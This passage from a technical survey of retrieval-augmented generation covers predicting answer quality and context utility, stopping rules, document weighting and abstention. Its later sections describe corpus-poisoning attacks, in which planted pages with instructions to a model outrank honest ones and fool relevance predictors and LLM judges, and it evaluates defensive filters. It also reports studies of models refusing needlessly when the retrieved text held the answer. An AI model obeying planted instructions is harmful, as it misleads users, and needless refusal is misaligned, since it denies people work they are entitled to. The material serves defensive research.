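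$$U = F_1(\text{answer with documents}) - F_1(\text{answer without documents})$$

| Without documents | With documents | Answer quality | Context utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

If a model can give the boiler's pressure as 1.2 bar without the manual, the manual has a utility of 0 for that question, however good it is. A utility of 0 can also mean that the model couldn't answer on its own and the documents didn't help.

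The researchers used the same 3,610 questions, but ran a single search and had Llama-3-8B answer from the top two passages. They combined five QPP methods with three other kinds of feature in a linear regression fitted to 8,757 other questions.

The first addition was perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, each based on what came before, the perplexity is

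$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a perplexity of 2.5, and two with probabilities of 0.9 give 1.11. *Answer perplexity* is the perplexity of the answer, given the question and the documents. It is low when the model gave a high probability to each token it wrote. *Context perplexity* is the perplexity of the documents, given the question, so it can be computed without an answer. It is low when the text of the documents is close to what the model would predict.

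The next features were readability formulas, which schools and publishers use to grade texts for human readers. Some count unfamiliar words, some measure the complexity of sentences, and one counts characters. The last feature was a score from QualT5, a model that estimates a document's quality without using a query. Quality here means general usefulness for search, so a clear, informative page could score well even if it were false.

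The table shows the Spearman correlations for two of the three retrievers.

| Features | Answer quality, BM25 | Answer quality, E5 | Context utility, BM25 | Context utility, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five QPP methods | 0.245 | 0.295 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| QPP and context perplexity | 0.282 | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| QPP, context perplexity, readability and document quality | 0.295 | 0.309 | 0.238 | 0.209 |
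| Answer perplexity alone | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| QPP and answer perplexity | 0.351 | 0.392 | 0.239 | 0.251 |
| All features | 0.373 | 0.397 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

With E5, the correlation with answer quality rises from 0.295 to about 0.40. Under the normal assumption, this means ordering 64% of pairs correctly instead of 60%. Almost all of that gain comes from answer perplexity, which is available only after the model has written its answer. Before then, nothing added to QPP made a significant difference with E5. Context perplexity did help with BM25, perhaps because a weaker retriever's results vary more. Readability and document quality added little for either retriever.

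As the number of passages rose from two to ten with E5, the features available before the answer became less accurate and answer perplexity became more accurate. With ten passages, the full combination was barely better than answer perplexity alone.

Both kinds of perplexity have a weakness as measures of trust. A model trained before September 2022 would probably assign higher perplexity to a page that calls Charles king than to an old page that calls him heir, so context perplexity could count against the correct page. Answer perplexity is a form of confidence, and in the NOVA experiments wrong passages left the models' stated confidence almost unchanged. Those experiments did not measure token probabilities, which may behave differently.

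*Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu and Qi, 2025) uses a related measure, how strongly a document and a question predict each other, to select and arrange prompts. *SePer* (Dai) uses another, which measures how useful retrieval is by how much it reduces a version of perplexity based on meaning instead of exact wording.

### Why utility is harder to predict

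Tian and colleagues give the example of a question from Natural Questions, "who has won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" Without any documents, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar". The retriever then found a passage about a player who won the award a record six times, but the passage left out his name. Assessors had marked the passage as relevant, yet when it was added to the input, the model no longer gave the correct answer. If the new answer shares no words with the reference answer, the utility is −1, even though a relevance-based predictor should rate this search highly.

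QPP misses this because it uses only the query and the search results. It would give the same estimate for a model that could already answer the question and for one that had no information about Abdul-Jabbar, even though the utility can be −1 for the first and 0 for the second. Answer quality also depends on the model's own knowledge, but less directly, since a good passage usually leads to a good answer whether or not the model needed it. With E5, MaxScore had a correlation of 0.23 with answer quality and only 0.13 with utility.

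Utility is also a difference between two scores, so a predictor has to predict both correctly. If it correctly predicts a good answer with the documents but can't predict whether the model would have answered well without them, it can't distinguish a utility of 1 from a utility of 0.

### Using what the model already knows

If the missing information is the answer the model would give without retrieval, adding that answer should improve a predictor. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested this in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, using Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, with the top five Wikipedia passages from BM25 or E5. Retrieval improved answers on average, but it made over 30% of them worse on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article.

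Their target is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' scores, so an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. They scored answers in three ways, all based on similarity of meaning instead of shared words. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. The ranges are across models, retrievers, question sets and scoring methods.

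| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| The question and word statistics, such as IDF | About 0 to 0.1 |
| Retrieval scores, such as NQC and WIG | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| The text of the question and passages, with training | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The model's internal state before it answers, with training | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The passages and both finished answers, with training | 0.45 to 0.89 |

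These figures aren't directly comparable with the Spearman correlations above, because the target and the coefficient are both different. Within the table, predictors built for search engines do worst, and predictors do better the closer they get to the model's own knowledge.

Internal Prober, the predictor in the fourth row, has the model read the question once alone and once with the passages. Small trained additions to the model then estimate the quality of each answer before the model writes anything. Internal Prober needs access to the model's internals, so developers who use a commercial model through an interface can't run it. The predictor in the last row comes close to grading two completed answers side by side, and it reached 0.89 only on TriviaQA, with one scoring method. Dado and colleagues include it mainly as a reference point because it requires two full answers to every question.

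Training also makes a predictor specific to its setting. The predictors that read text were trained on 24,000 questions for each question set, with a separate version for each of the 36 combinations of model, retriever, question set and scoring method. Dado and colleagues tested some of these predictors with a scoring method they hadn't been trained on, but not with a different model, retriever or question set.

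Huly's *Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion*, an earlier paper from the same group, found much the same order on a different task. It predicted how much retrieved text would lower a model's perplexity as the model continued a passage. Predictors trained for the task clearly beat those designed for document search. Combining the trained predictors with signals from the model's next-token probabilities worked better than using those signals alone.

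### Estimates partway through a search

An agent that searches several times needs an estimate after each search. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (September 2026) returned to Search-R1 and R1-Searcher with over 22,000 questions that need several facts, in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. After each search, they inserted the marker that starts an answer, which forced the agent to give the best answer it had. The F1 of this forced answer is the partial quality, and its change since the previous search is the partial utility.

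Most searches did not change the agent's answer. A typical run had one search that changed it substantially, usually an early one, and later searches added little. When a run ended with a worse answer than the agent had before searching, the answer also tended to get worse early, and later searches rarely corrected it. A predictor that could identify the decisive search would therefore be useful, for example to let the agent stop searching early.

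The researchers combined QPP scores with measures of how much the results and the reasoning had changed since the last search, and how close they still were to the original question. For Search-R1, these signals had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with partial quality and 0.20 with partial utility. Adding small trained text models and the probability of the forced answer raised the correlations to 0.44 and 0.31. The best results for R1-Searcher were 0.40 for quality and 0.32 for utility, so utility was again harder to predict for both agents.

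The probability of the forced answer transferred poorly between agents. By itself, it had a correlation of 0.35 with partial quality for Search-R1 but 0.09 for R1-Searcher, although both agents come from the same base model. A short history was more helpful for R1-Searcher. Letting the predictor compare the untrained signals across the last five searches, instead of using only the current one, raised their correlation with partial quality from 0.22 to 0.31.

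### When a better ranking doesn't give a better answer

There is evidence that even a perfect estimate of relevance would not reliably predict the quality of the answer, so the weak correlations might not be due only to QPP estimating relevance badly. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite each of 56 questions in 30 ways, then used every version to search MS MARCO's 138 million web passages with BM25 and a dense retriever. Human assessors had listed the facts that a good answer to each question should contain, so the researchers could score both the ranking and the answer.

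NQC predicted how well the dense retriever ranked documents for a rewrite (its Pearson correlation with nDCG@5 was 0.33), but not the quality of the resulting answer (a correlation of −0.04).

The researchers also tried several ways of picking one version of each question and compared the resulting answers. The scores below are for BM25 and count essential facts under the strictest marking.

| How the version was chosen | Ranking (nDCG@5) | Answer score |
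|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Highest maximum IDF | 0.360 | 0.377 |
| Highest true nDCG@5 | 0.644 | 0.344 |
| Highest true answer score | 0.374 | 0.536 |

Even choosing by the true nDCG@5, as a perfect predictor would, recovered less than half of the possible improvement in the answers. nDCG scores five passages that all repeat one fact as highly as five that each supply a different one, so it doesn't measure the coverage that a long answer needs.

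IDF ignores the search results, yet it was the best of about two dozen predictors. With that many predictors and only 56 questions, its lead over the flawless ranking may be luck. The model that wrote the answers also saw the rewritten question, and some rewriting methods add a draft answer or an explanation of the topic. A rewrite with rare, specific words may therefore have helped the model directly, rather than through the retrieved passages.

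These results come from comparing versions of the same question, which is harder than separating easy questions from difficult ones. An agent has to do both, because it must decide which of its answers to doubt and which wording to use for its next search.

### Small models, Wikipedia and no attacker

Except in the test of rewritten questions, the question-answering experiments used models with 7 to 10 billion parameters and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A current leading model can answer many more of these questions from memory, so documents would have a utility of 0 more often, and a predictor fitted to a small model would probably overestimate their benefit. Stronger models may also be better at ignoring a passage like the one about the MVP award. The correlations could go up or down, so a developer would need to measure them again for each model.

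The choice of Wikipedia matters more for trust because its articles are mostly accurate, so a passage relevant to a factual question usually supports the right answer. Part of the correlation between estimated relevance and answer quality therefore comes from Wikipedia's reliability, which the predictor doesn't measure. The researchers planted no false pages in any of these tests, so the correlations could be much weaker for a search like the one about the boiler.

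## Acting on an estimate by searching again, stopping or weighting documents

An estimate too weak to show whether to believe a particular answer can still help when a wrong decision does little harm, such as causing one unnecessary search. An agent can use it to decide when to stop searching, to choose between wordings of a query, or to give some documents more weight than others. The agent can also tell the model that a document is doubtful, or decline to answer.

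### Stopping once the answer is good enough

Later searches rarely improved an agent's answer, so Tian and colleagues built a stopping rule from their predictions of partial quality (how good the answer would be if the agent stopped now) and partial utility (how much the last search changed it).

| Predicted quality | Predicted change | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Stops and answers |
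| High | Low | Continues |
| Low | High | Continues |
| Low | Low | Returns to the earliest answer with high predicted quality, or continues if there is none |

With Search-R1, the rule cut the average number of searches from 3.21 to 2.86, or 11%, and kept 97.6% of the final F1. Here "high" meant a predicted quality of at least 0.3 and a predicted change of at least 0.2. Raising the threshold for predicted change to 0.3 kept 98.5% of the F1 but used 0.06 more searches per question. Capping every run at the same number of searches reduced quality much more sharply.

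The rule saves about one search for every three questions. The quality threshold is also lenient, since Search-R1's final answers averaged an F1 of about 0.45. An agent that already knows the answer may save nothing, because its first search brings no improvement and it then continues, following the second row of the table. The researchers didn't test the rule on R1-Searcher, which averages only 2.4 searches and so has less to save.

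The rule needs small text models trained on runs with known answers, but these take little computation to run. Making the agent answer after every search, so that the answer's probability can be used as an extra signal, takes about as much computation as an ordinary step of the agent and improved the results only slightly.

The main risk of stopping early is returning a wrong answer that the next search would have corrected. A developer can measure this by running the agent without the stopping rule on a sample of questions and comparing its final answers with those the rule would have returned. It also helps to count the questions where only the full run gives the right answer, because average accuracy can hide these losses if stopping early prevents a decline on other questions.

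### Choosing among rewritten queries

If the results look poor, the agent can reword its query. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested 30 rewrites per question, produced by running six methods five times each. One method, Query2Doc, has the model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then searches with that document's words. The table shows the answer scores under the strictest marking.

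| Version of the question | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.227 | 0.328 |
| Best single rewriting method | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Version with the highest maximum IDF | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| Version with the highest NQC | 0.355 | 0.321 |
| Best version in hindsight | 0.536 | 0.569 |

Most of the gain comes from simply rewriting the question. With BM25, the best single method improves results by 0.122, compared with 0.150 for IDF. With the dense retriever, the improvements are 0.047 and 0.058. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The last row probably overstates what a better predictor could achieve, because the best of 31 answers would score above average even if all the queries were equally good.

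Choosing by IDF requires a model call for each rewrite but only one search and one answer. Choosing by NQC requires a search for every version, and with the dense retriever it led to slightly worse answers than the original questions did. Two of the predictors matched the original question's scores on every measure, which suggests they always picked the original and so had no effect. Logging which version is chosen would show when a selector does this.

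Improving search queries can make a model worse at declining questions it can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of this ability, added query rewriting and reranking to a search system, and all 12 models in that comparison then declined correctly less often. A developer who adds rewriting should therefore recheck refusals as well as accuracy.

### Weighting documents inside the model

Before a language model writes each token, its attention layers compute a raw score for every earlier token and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares determine how much the model draws on each token. The standard calculation doesn't use the retriever's rating of a document, but *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes it to include that rating.

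1. Each of the ten retrieved documents gets three scores. The first is the retriever's similarity score. The second comes from a language model that reranks documents. The third comes from a QPP model and measures how strongly it favours the word "relevant" after reading the question and the document.
2. The system adds half of the second and third scores to the first.
3. It divides each total by the highest total in the list, so the best document scores 1. Every token in a document receives that document's score, and the tokens of the question and instructions receive 1.
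4. It multiplies the raw attention scores by these numbers before converting them into shares.

In the paper's notation, step 4 is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V,S)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{S\cdot QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *S* holds the document scores, *QK*ᵀ gives the raw attention scores, *dₖ* is a constant that keeps them in a manageable range and *V* holds the content that the model draws on.

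Suppose a token from the question has a raw score of 2, and one token from each of two documents has a raw score of 3. The shares are 16%, 42% and 42%. If the second document's quality score is 0.5, its token's raw score falls to 1.5 and the shares become 23%, 63% and 14%.

The model has to learn to work with the altered attention, so the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of questions. For robustness, they kept the top five documents, replaced the other five with three lower-ranked documents and two irrelevant ones, and shuffled the list. Shuffling stops the model from using a document's position instead of its score. The table shows the average F1 (%) on five sets of questions.

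| Method | Ordinary top ten | Five of ten replaced | All ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no fine-tuning | 17.4 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning without scores | 29.7 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| RbFT (fine-tuning to detect poor passages) | 34.2 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| OpenDecoder | 34.9 | 34.2 | 27.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary RAG comes from fine-tuning. Basic score guidance raised F1 by about three points over plain fine-tuning, both with ordinary retrieval results and with ten irrelevant documents. Combining all three scores helped on HotpotQA but did worse than basic guidance on Natural Questions and PopQA.

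Step 3 gives two documents with totals of 0.2 and 0.1 the same weights, 1 and 0.5, as two documents with totals of 0.9 and 0.45. Mo and colleagues intend the model to fall back on its memory when every document scores badly, but dividing by the highest total removes the information that the whole list is bad. The gain with ten irrelevant documents must therefore come from something else, perhaps the fine-tuning. Step 4 can increase the share of attention that a token from a doubtful document receives, because raw attention scores can be negative and multiplying −2 by 0.5 gives −1.

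*ReFilter*, by Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), weights retrieved text without an outside score. Three retrieved passages go to a separate encoder instead of the prompt, and the encoder turns them into a list of token representations. For each token, a small trained gate compares the representation with the language model's current state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each representation by this number and by a learned weight for its position, adds up the results, rescales the sum and adds it to the model's internal state.

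ReFilter loses the same information as OpenDecoder, even though its gates don't have to add up to 1 and could in principle all be low when every passage is useless. The rescaling step, called layer normalization, cancels any change that affects all tokens equally, so halving every gate barely changes what ReFilter adds to the model's state.

ReFilter had a higher average F1 than ordinary RAG with all four models when it was trained on each test's own training questions (37.1 against 34.3 with Qwen2.5-14B, for example). When it was trained on general data, it did no better than ordinary RAG with Qwen2.5-14B (34.2) or the smallest Llama model. Removing the gates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the average from 25.2 to 24.4 but raised the score on two of the four tests. ReFilter took longer than ordinary RAG for a single question (280 against 212 milliseconds), though less time per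 question in large batches.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, so they don't work with a commercial model available only through an interface. OpenDecoder can accept any score a developer supplies, including one for reliability, but ReFilter's gates have no input for such a score. With relevance scores, OpenDecoder gives the most weight to the page that best matches the query, whether or not the page is accurate. Two of its scores also come from language models, which *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found vulnerable to instructions inserted in a passage.

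A developer can test any weighting method by giving it only useless documents and checking whether the model's answers match those it produces without documents.

### Telling the model that a document is doubtful

Stating a source's reliability in the prompt takes only a few tokens, but small models barely respond to it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on questions with four options. The prompt named the option a predictor had chosen and stated how often the predictor was right. The table's second column applies Bayes' rule to options whose initial probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as they roughly were in the test. The other columns show how often the models chose the named option.

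| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction given | – | 49% | 49% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% (pure guessing) | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | 94% |

If a predictor is right 5% of the time, its answer is evidence against the option it names, yet both models moved towards that option. They couldn't work out what the low accuracy implied, although they did move away from an option when a professor directly said it was *not* the answer.

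The researchers also put the suggestion in a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer page, with and without a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on it. Without the warning, a professor's suggestion was strong enough, on average, to raise an option's probability from 50% to about 97%. With it, the probability would still reach 85% to 89%.

Larger models vary in how much they respond to information about a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude and Gemma models responded differently to sources labelled 20%, 50% and 90% reliable, while Qwen3-32B followed misleading suggestions at similar rates for all three. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when the source was labelled 20% reliable but abandoned it when the label was 90%. That might be a reasonable response to the label, so the developer has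 to make sure the number is right. GPT-6 Sol also responded strongly to track records in the experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu.

A good way to test whether a label works is to swap the labels on two conflicting documents and count how many answers change. Asking a model to rate a document is a worse test, because a label can change the rating without changing what the model does. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said they had written it, but were no less likely to correct it.

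The label should also specify what to assume if the document is wrong. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) includes this in its prompts when it states a reliability, because the number alone doesn't determine how far the model should change its estimate. For the boiler, "this page is 50% reliable" doesn't specify whether, if the page is wrong, the true pressure is probably close to the page's figure or could be anything.

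### Declining to answer

An agent can also decline to answer because it hasn't found enough evidence. Across 40 configurations in *DeclineCraft*, the average rate of correct refusals rose from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% after one search. Letting the model request up to two more searches then lowered the rate and added little accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined after the first search, then searched further and answered from a passage about a different subject, Magma Cubes. The extra searches also added more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new queries from that of a longer input. Either way, an agent that searches again after every low estimate may eventually find something that only looks like an answer.

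Missing evidence is much easier for a model to recognize than false evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, all five passages lacked the answer, and in another, one of the five was a good passage with the answer changed. For a question about who sang a song, for example, the altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The prompt told the models to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information.

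The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the passage lacked the answer, but 41.6% when it gave a false one, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or number. Asking the models to reason first changed little. The prompt has them judge whether the evidence is sufficient to answer the question, and a passage with a false answer meets that standard.

Setiawan then compared each answer with the one the model gave from memory. If the model was at least 50% confident in its memory and the two answers differed, the system declined to answer. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it discarded many correct answers and took two model calls per question. Like NOVA's rule about contradictions, this method would reject a correct new page that contradicted an outdated memory. A second version used a separate model to check whether any passage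 contradicted the remembered answer. It kept more correct answers but failed when the remembered answer agreed with the false passage.

Needless refusals are easy to overlook. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced one third of a commercial product's failures in pilot runs to refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4 highly on declining when it should, but found that it tended to decline when the evidence was sufficient too. To find such cases, a developer has to save the retrieved text with every refusal and check whether it contained the answer.

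### The boiler question

Suppose the agent first searches for "C4 cold pressure" and gets pages about car tyres. The highest retrieval score is 0.40, which is low for this retriever, so the agent writes two new queries, "boiler pressure warning" and "Marlow C4 boiler cold pressure". It chooses the second because that query contains the rarest word, "Marlow". If that search had also scored badly, the agent could have told the user that it found nothing about the boiler. The estimate is useful here because the problem is relevance.

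The second search returns the five pages from the earlier example, with scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.45. The predicted quality of the answer is 0.6 and the predicted change is 0.5, both above the thresholds, so the agent stops searching. Dividing each score by the highest gives weights of 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and 0.50. The valve seller's guide and the homeowner's blog, which both give 2.5 bar, get more weight than the maker's support page and manual, which give 1.2 bar. If the agent labels the lowest-scoring page as doubtful, it warns the model about the encyclopedia article, which is accurate. The agent has no reason to decline to answer, because the pages contain an answer.

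The agent could easily tell the user to fill the system to 2.5 bar. Checking the answer against the model's memory would prevent this only if that memory contained a different figure. The list contains two better clues: the pages disagree, and the maker published two of them. The retrieval scores include neither clue.

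## Testing the estimates against documents written to deceive

The valve seller's guide came first in the boiler search because the seller wrote it to match that search. A page's author controls its words, and therefore its retrieval score and embedding. Most QPP methods use only this information, and the tests described so far used collections that nobody had tampered with.

There seems to be no published test of NQC, MaxScore or A-Pair-Ratio on results that contain planted pages. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) mentions earlier work that predicted query performance by adding random noise to documents and measuring how much the ranking changed. Random noise is a poor model of deliberate attempts to raise a page's rank. The claims below about the predictors are therefore inferred from their formulas and supported, where possible, by tests of similar signals.

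### What the formulas imply

List B had scores of 7.2, 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, and their small spread gave it an NQC of 0.14. Suppose an attacker's page replaces the last result and scores 20. The average rises to 9.64, and the squared differences add up to 134.2. Dividing by five gives 26.8, and the square root of that is the new NQC, 5.2. The honest list A had an NQC of 3.16, so the corrupted list looks better than list A by this measure.

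More planted pages don't always raise NQC further, and the same attack can give a very high value or zero depending on *k*, the number of top results included. Suppose each planted page scores 20 and each honest page scores 7. Two or three planted pages out of five give an NQC of 6.4, but five out of five give zero, because the scores no longer differ. If the developer computes NQC over the top ten instead, five planted pages and five honest ones give 6.5, the highest value possible with these scores.

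MaxScore rises from 7.2 to 20 with the first planted page and stays there. Any page that outscores all the honest ones raises MaxScore by definition, so a test of whether planted pages reach first place is also a test of MaxScore. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write false pages that rank highly. With one planted page per query, the best model's pages ranked first for 89% of queries on a commercial embedding model from Cohere and 68% on RankLLaMA, averaged over eight collections. Planted pages distort MaxScore most when the honest results are poor. On a reranker with scores from 0 to 1, a planted page might raise MaxScore from 0.05 to 0.98, but it could barely raise it if an honest page already scored 0.98.

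Coherence probably also rises if the attacker plants several similar pages. In the earlier A-Pair-Ratio example, replacing the top two documents with planted pages that have similarities of 0.95 to the query and 0.98 to each other raises the ratio from 4.8 to 6.3. The box in the volume version of Dense-QPP would shrink for the same reason, and a smaller box also counts as a better result.

Average IDF hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on the results and a few extra pages barely affect the word counts of a large collection. A language model's relevance labels do depend on the results, but even a perfect judge would label the valve seller's guide "Relevant".

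### Treating a high score as suspicious

A developer could treat an unusual retrieval score as a sign of tampering. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that compute statistics from the retrieval scores and decline to answer when the result crosses a threshold. They set the threshold to give false alarms on about 1% of clean searches. The system retrieved five passages per question. With one planted passage, a detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's text, but with five planted passages it stopped none.

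This is the closest thing to a direct test of QPP under attack, and its results are consistent with how NQC is calculated. One planted passage stands out from four honest ones, but five planted passages fill the list, so there are no honest ones to contrast with them.

It also shows that a developer can't use the same number both to predict search quality and to detect attacks without knowing what is normal. An NQC of 5.2 counts as a sign of a good search in a QPP method but as a sign of a possible attack in a detector. Honest pages can also stand out, such as a help page that uses the user's exact question as its heading. The boiler search wouldn't trigger an alarm, because the seller's guide scored only slightly higher than the homeowner's blog.

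Coherence can also be a sign of either useful evidence or planted passages. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one defence that removes passages that form a tight group, as planted passages often do, and another that looks for too much overlap with the query. A-Pair-Ratio gives higher scores for both properties. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) notes that planted documents are often so close to the query in embedding space that a filter using only embeddings could confuse them with relevant, honest ones.

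### How much planted pages damage a ranking

If the estimates rise under attack, it matters whether the true quality rises or falls. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using 623 queries from two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (nutrition and health). For each query, they added five pages containing the query and instructions to a language model. These made up only 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after the attack.

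| Retriever | SciFact, clean | SciFact, five planted | NFCorpus, clean | NFCorpus, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.181 |
| LSA (an older method that groups related words) | 0.295 | 0.119 | 0.221 | 0.131 |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.267 | 0.160 |
| BGE-small (a neural dense retriever) | 0.713 | 0.271 | 0.345 | 0.205 |

The loss was between 40% and 62% on the three classical retrievers. These pages add nothing to the nDCG score, but a planted page like the valve seller's guide would count as relevant and could leave the score high.

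To find out what made the pages rank so well, Sung and colleagues also planted pages containing only the query and pages containing the query plus harmless text. With BM25 on SciFact, all three versions did exactly the same damage. The extra text made more difference with LSA, and on NFCorpus pages with the instructions did slightly less damage than pages with only the query. So the pages succeed mainly because they resemble the query, and a retriever can't be expected to detect that the rest of the text is hostile.

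On SciFact with the combined retriever, a single planted page reached the top ten for every query, and adding more mostly pushed genuine pages down the ranking. Even with five planted pages, 55% of the searches returned at least one page that assessors had marked as relevant, so an agent that discarded the whole list would lose that evidence.

An attacker doesn't need a query's exact wording either, which matters because agents write their own queries. Sung and colleagues took 162 SciFact queries with at least eight useful words and gave the attacker two of those words, chosen at random. Planted pages reached the top ten in 39.5% of searches with two words and 89.5% with four. In the boiler example, an attacker could easily guess "Marlow", "C4", "cold" and "pressure".

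### The cost of filtering by overlap

If planted pages are retrieved because they resemble the query, an obvious defence is to reject pages that resemble it too closely. Sung and colleagues computed the share of the query's words that each page contained, giving rare words more weight, and rejected pages above a limit. A limit of 95% removed every page that contained the full query, as expected, because those pages contain all of its words. The table shows the harder case, in which the planted pages contained only four of the query's words.

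| Filter | SciFact: searches with a planted page | SciFact: nDCG@10 with no attack | NFCorpus: searches with a planted page | NFCorpus: nDCG@10 with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.465 | – | 0.267 |
| Reject at 95% of the query's words | 78% | 0.440 | 22% | 0.134 |
| Reject at 40% | 5% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

The strict filter works, but it discards nearly everything useful. Even the lenient filter halves the quality of honest searches on NFCorpus, probably because queries there average only 2.5 useful words, so an honest page about the subject is likely to contain them all.

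Reranking for variety didn't help. Maximal marginal relevance penalizes a page for resembling pages already chosen, but it left the share of searches with a planted page at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. The method always picks the most relevant page first, which is often a planted one.

### Combining relevance with other evidence

A filter can do better if it asks why a page matches so well. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built an admission control, a step that decides which retrieved pages may enter the model's input. It is aimed at pages that combine search spam with instructions to the model. For each page it computes three quantities:

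- *r*, the retriever's relevance score, rescaled
- *a*, a spam score based on how the page uses the query's words, how much it repeats itself, how far it overlaps with other sources, and its markup
- *i*, how much the page's short phrases and letter sequences resemble instructions.

Logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into one number between 0 and 1, combines them into a risk score:

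$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)}}$$

The method learns the constants *b* and β from examples. The products *ar* and *ir* make the weight of the spam and instruction scores depend on a page's relevance. If *a* is 0.8, *ar* is 0.72 for a page with a relevance of 0.9 but only 0.16 for one with a relevance of 0.2. A high relevance score can therefore increase suspicion instead of trust.

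The filter withholds a page if *s* is above 0.973853, which happens when the sum in the exponent exceeds about 3.62. It works down the retriever's first 100 results, skips the pages it withholds and stops when it has accepted ten. The model therefore still gets a full list, in the original order. But skipping pages near the top can bring in a planted page from below tenth place.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 300 SciFact queries with four types of planted page, for a total of 1,200 cases per retriever. The filter cut exposure, the share of cases in which the planted page reached the model's input, from 0.94 to 0.16 with BM25, from 0.92 to 0.15 with BM25 and LSA combined, and from 0.85 to 0.14 with LSA alone. On a clean copy of the collection, it lowered nDCG@10 by at most 0.0018. Because the four cases from each query are related, the researchers treated the 300 queries as the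 independent units, which gives a cautious 95% interval of 63 to 94 percentage points for the reduction with BM25.

They also tried the spam and instruction scores separately. These are averages across the three retrievers.

| Filter | Exposure | Change in nDCG@10 on clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| Spam score only | 0.14 | −0.111 |
| Instruction score only | 0.42 | −0.007 |
| Combined risk score | 0.15 | −0.001 |

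The spam score alone stops about as many planted pages but removes many honest ones, presumably because honest pages on a topic also use the query's words. The combination looks far better, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each filter withheld a different share of honest pages. The researchers didn't test a version without the products, so we don't know whether *ar* and *ir* contribute anything.

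The filter had the most trouble with "doorway" pages, which open with a summary written for the query. With BM25, 23% of these got through, compared with 8% of pages with stuffed titles. Instructions phrased as ordinary questions were also hard to catch. With the combined retriever, half of the planted requests for an opinion on the text's sentiment reached the model's input.

#### A threshold that drifted

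Zhou and colleagues set the threshold using 154 separate queries, choosing the value that caught the most planted pages while withholding at most 0.5% of clean ones. They counted a page once for each search that returned it. The filter withheld 0.498% of clean pages on those queries. On the test queries, the same threshold withheld 0.59% with BM25, 0.62% with the combined retriever and 0.65% with LSA.

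The filter withheld only about one clean page in 150 to 170, but that is 18% to 30% over the limit, even without an attacker adapting to it. The threshold was set right at the limit, so a little extra error on new queries is expected. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the excess reflects chance or a real difference between the two sets of queries. The average can also hide concentrated harm, since a filter that withholds 0.6% of all pages might withhold every page from one honest publisher whose style looks like spam.

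#### What the test leaves open

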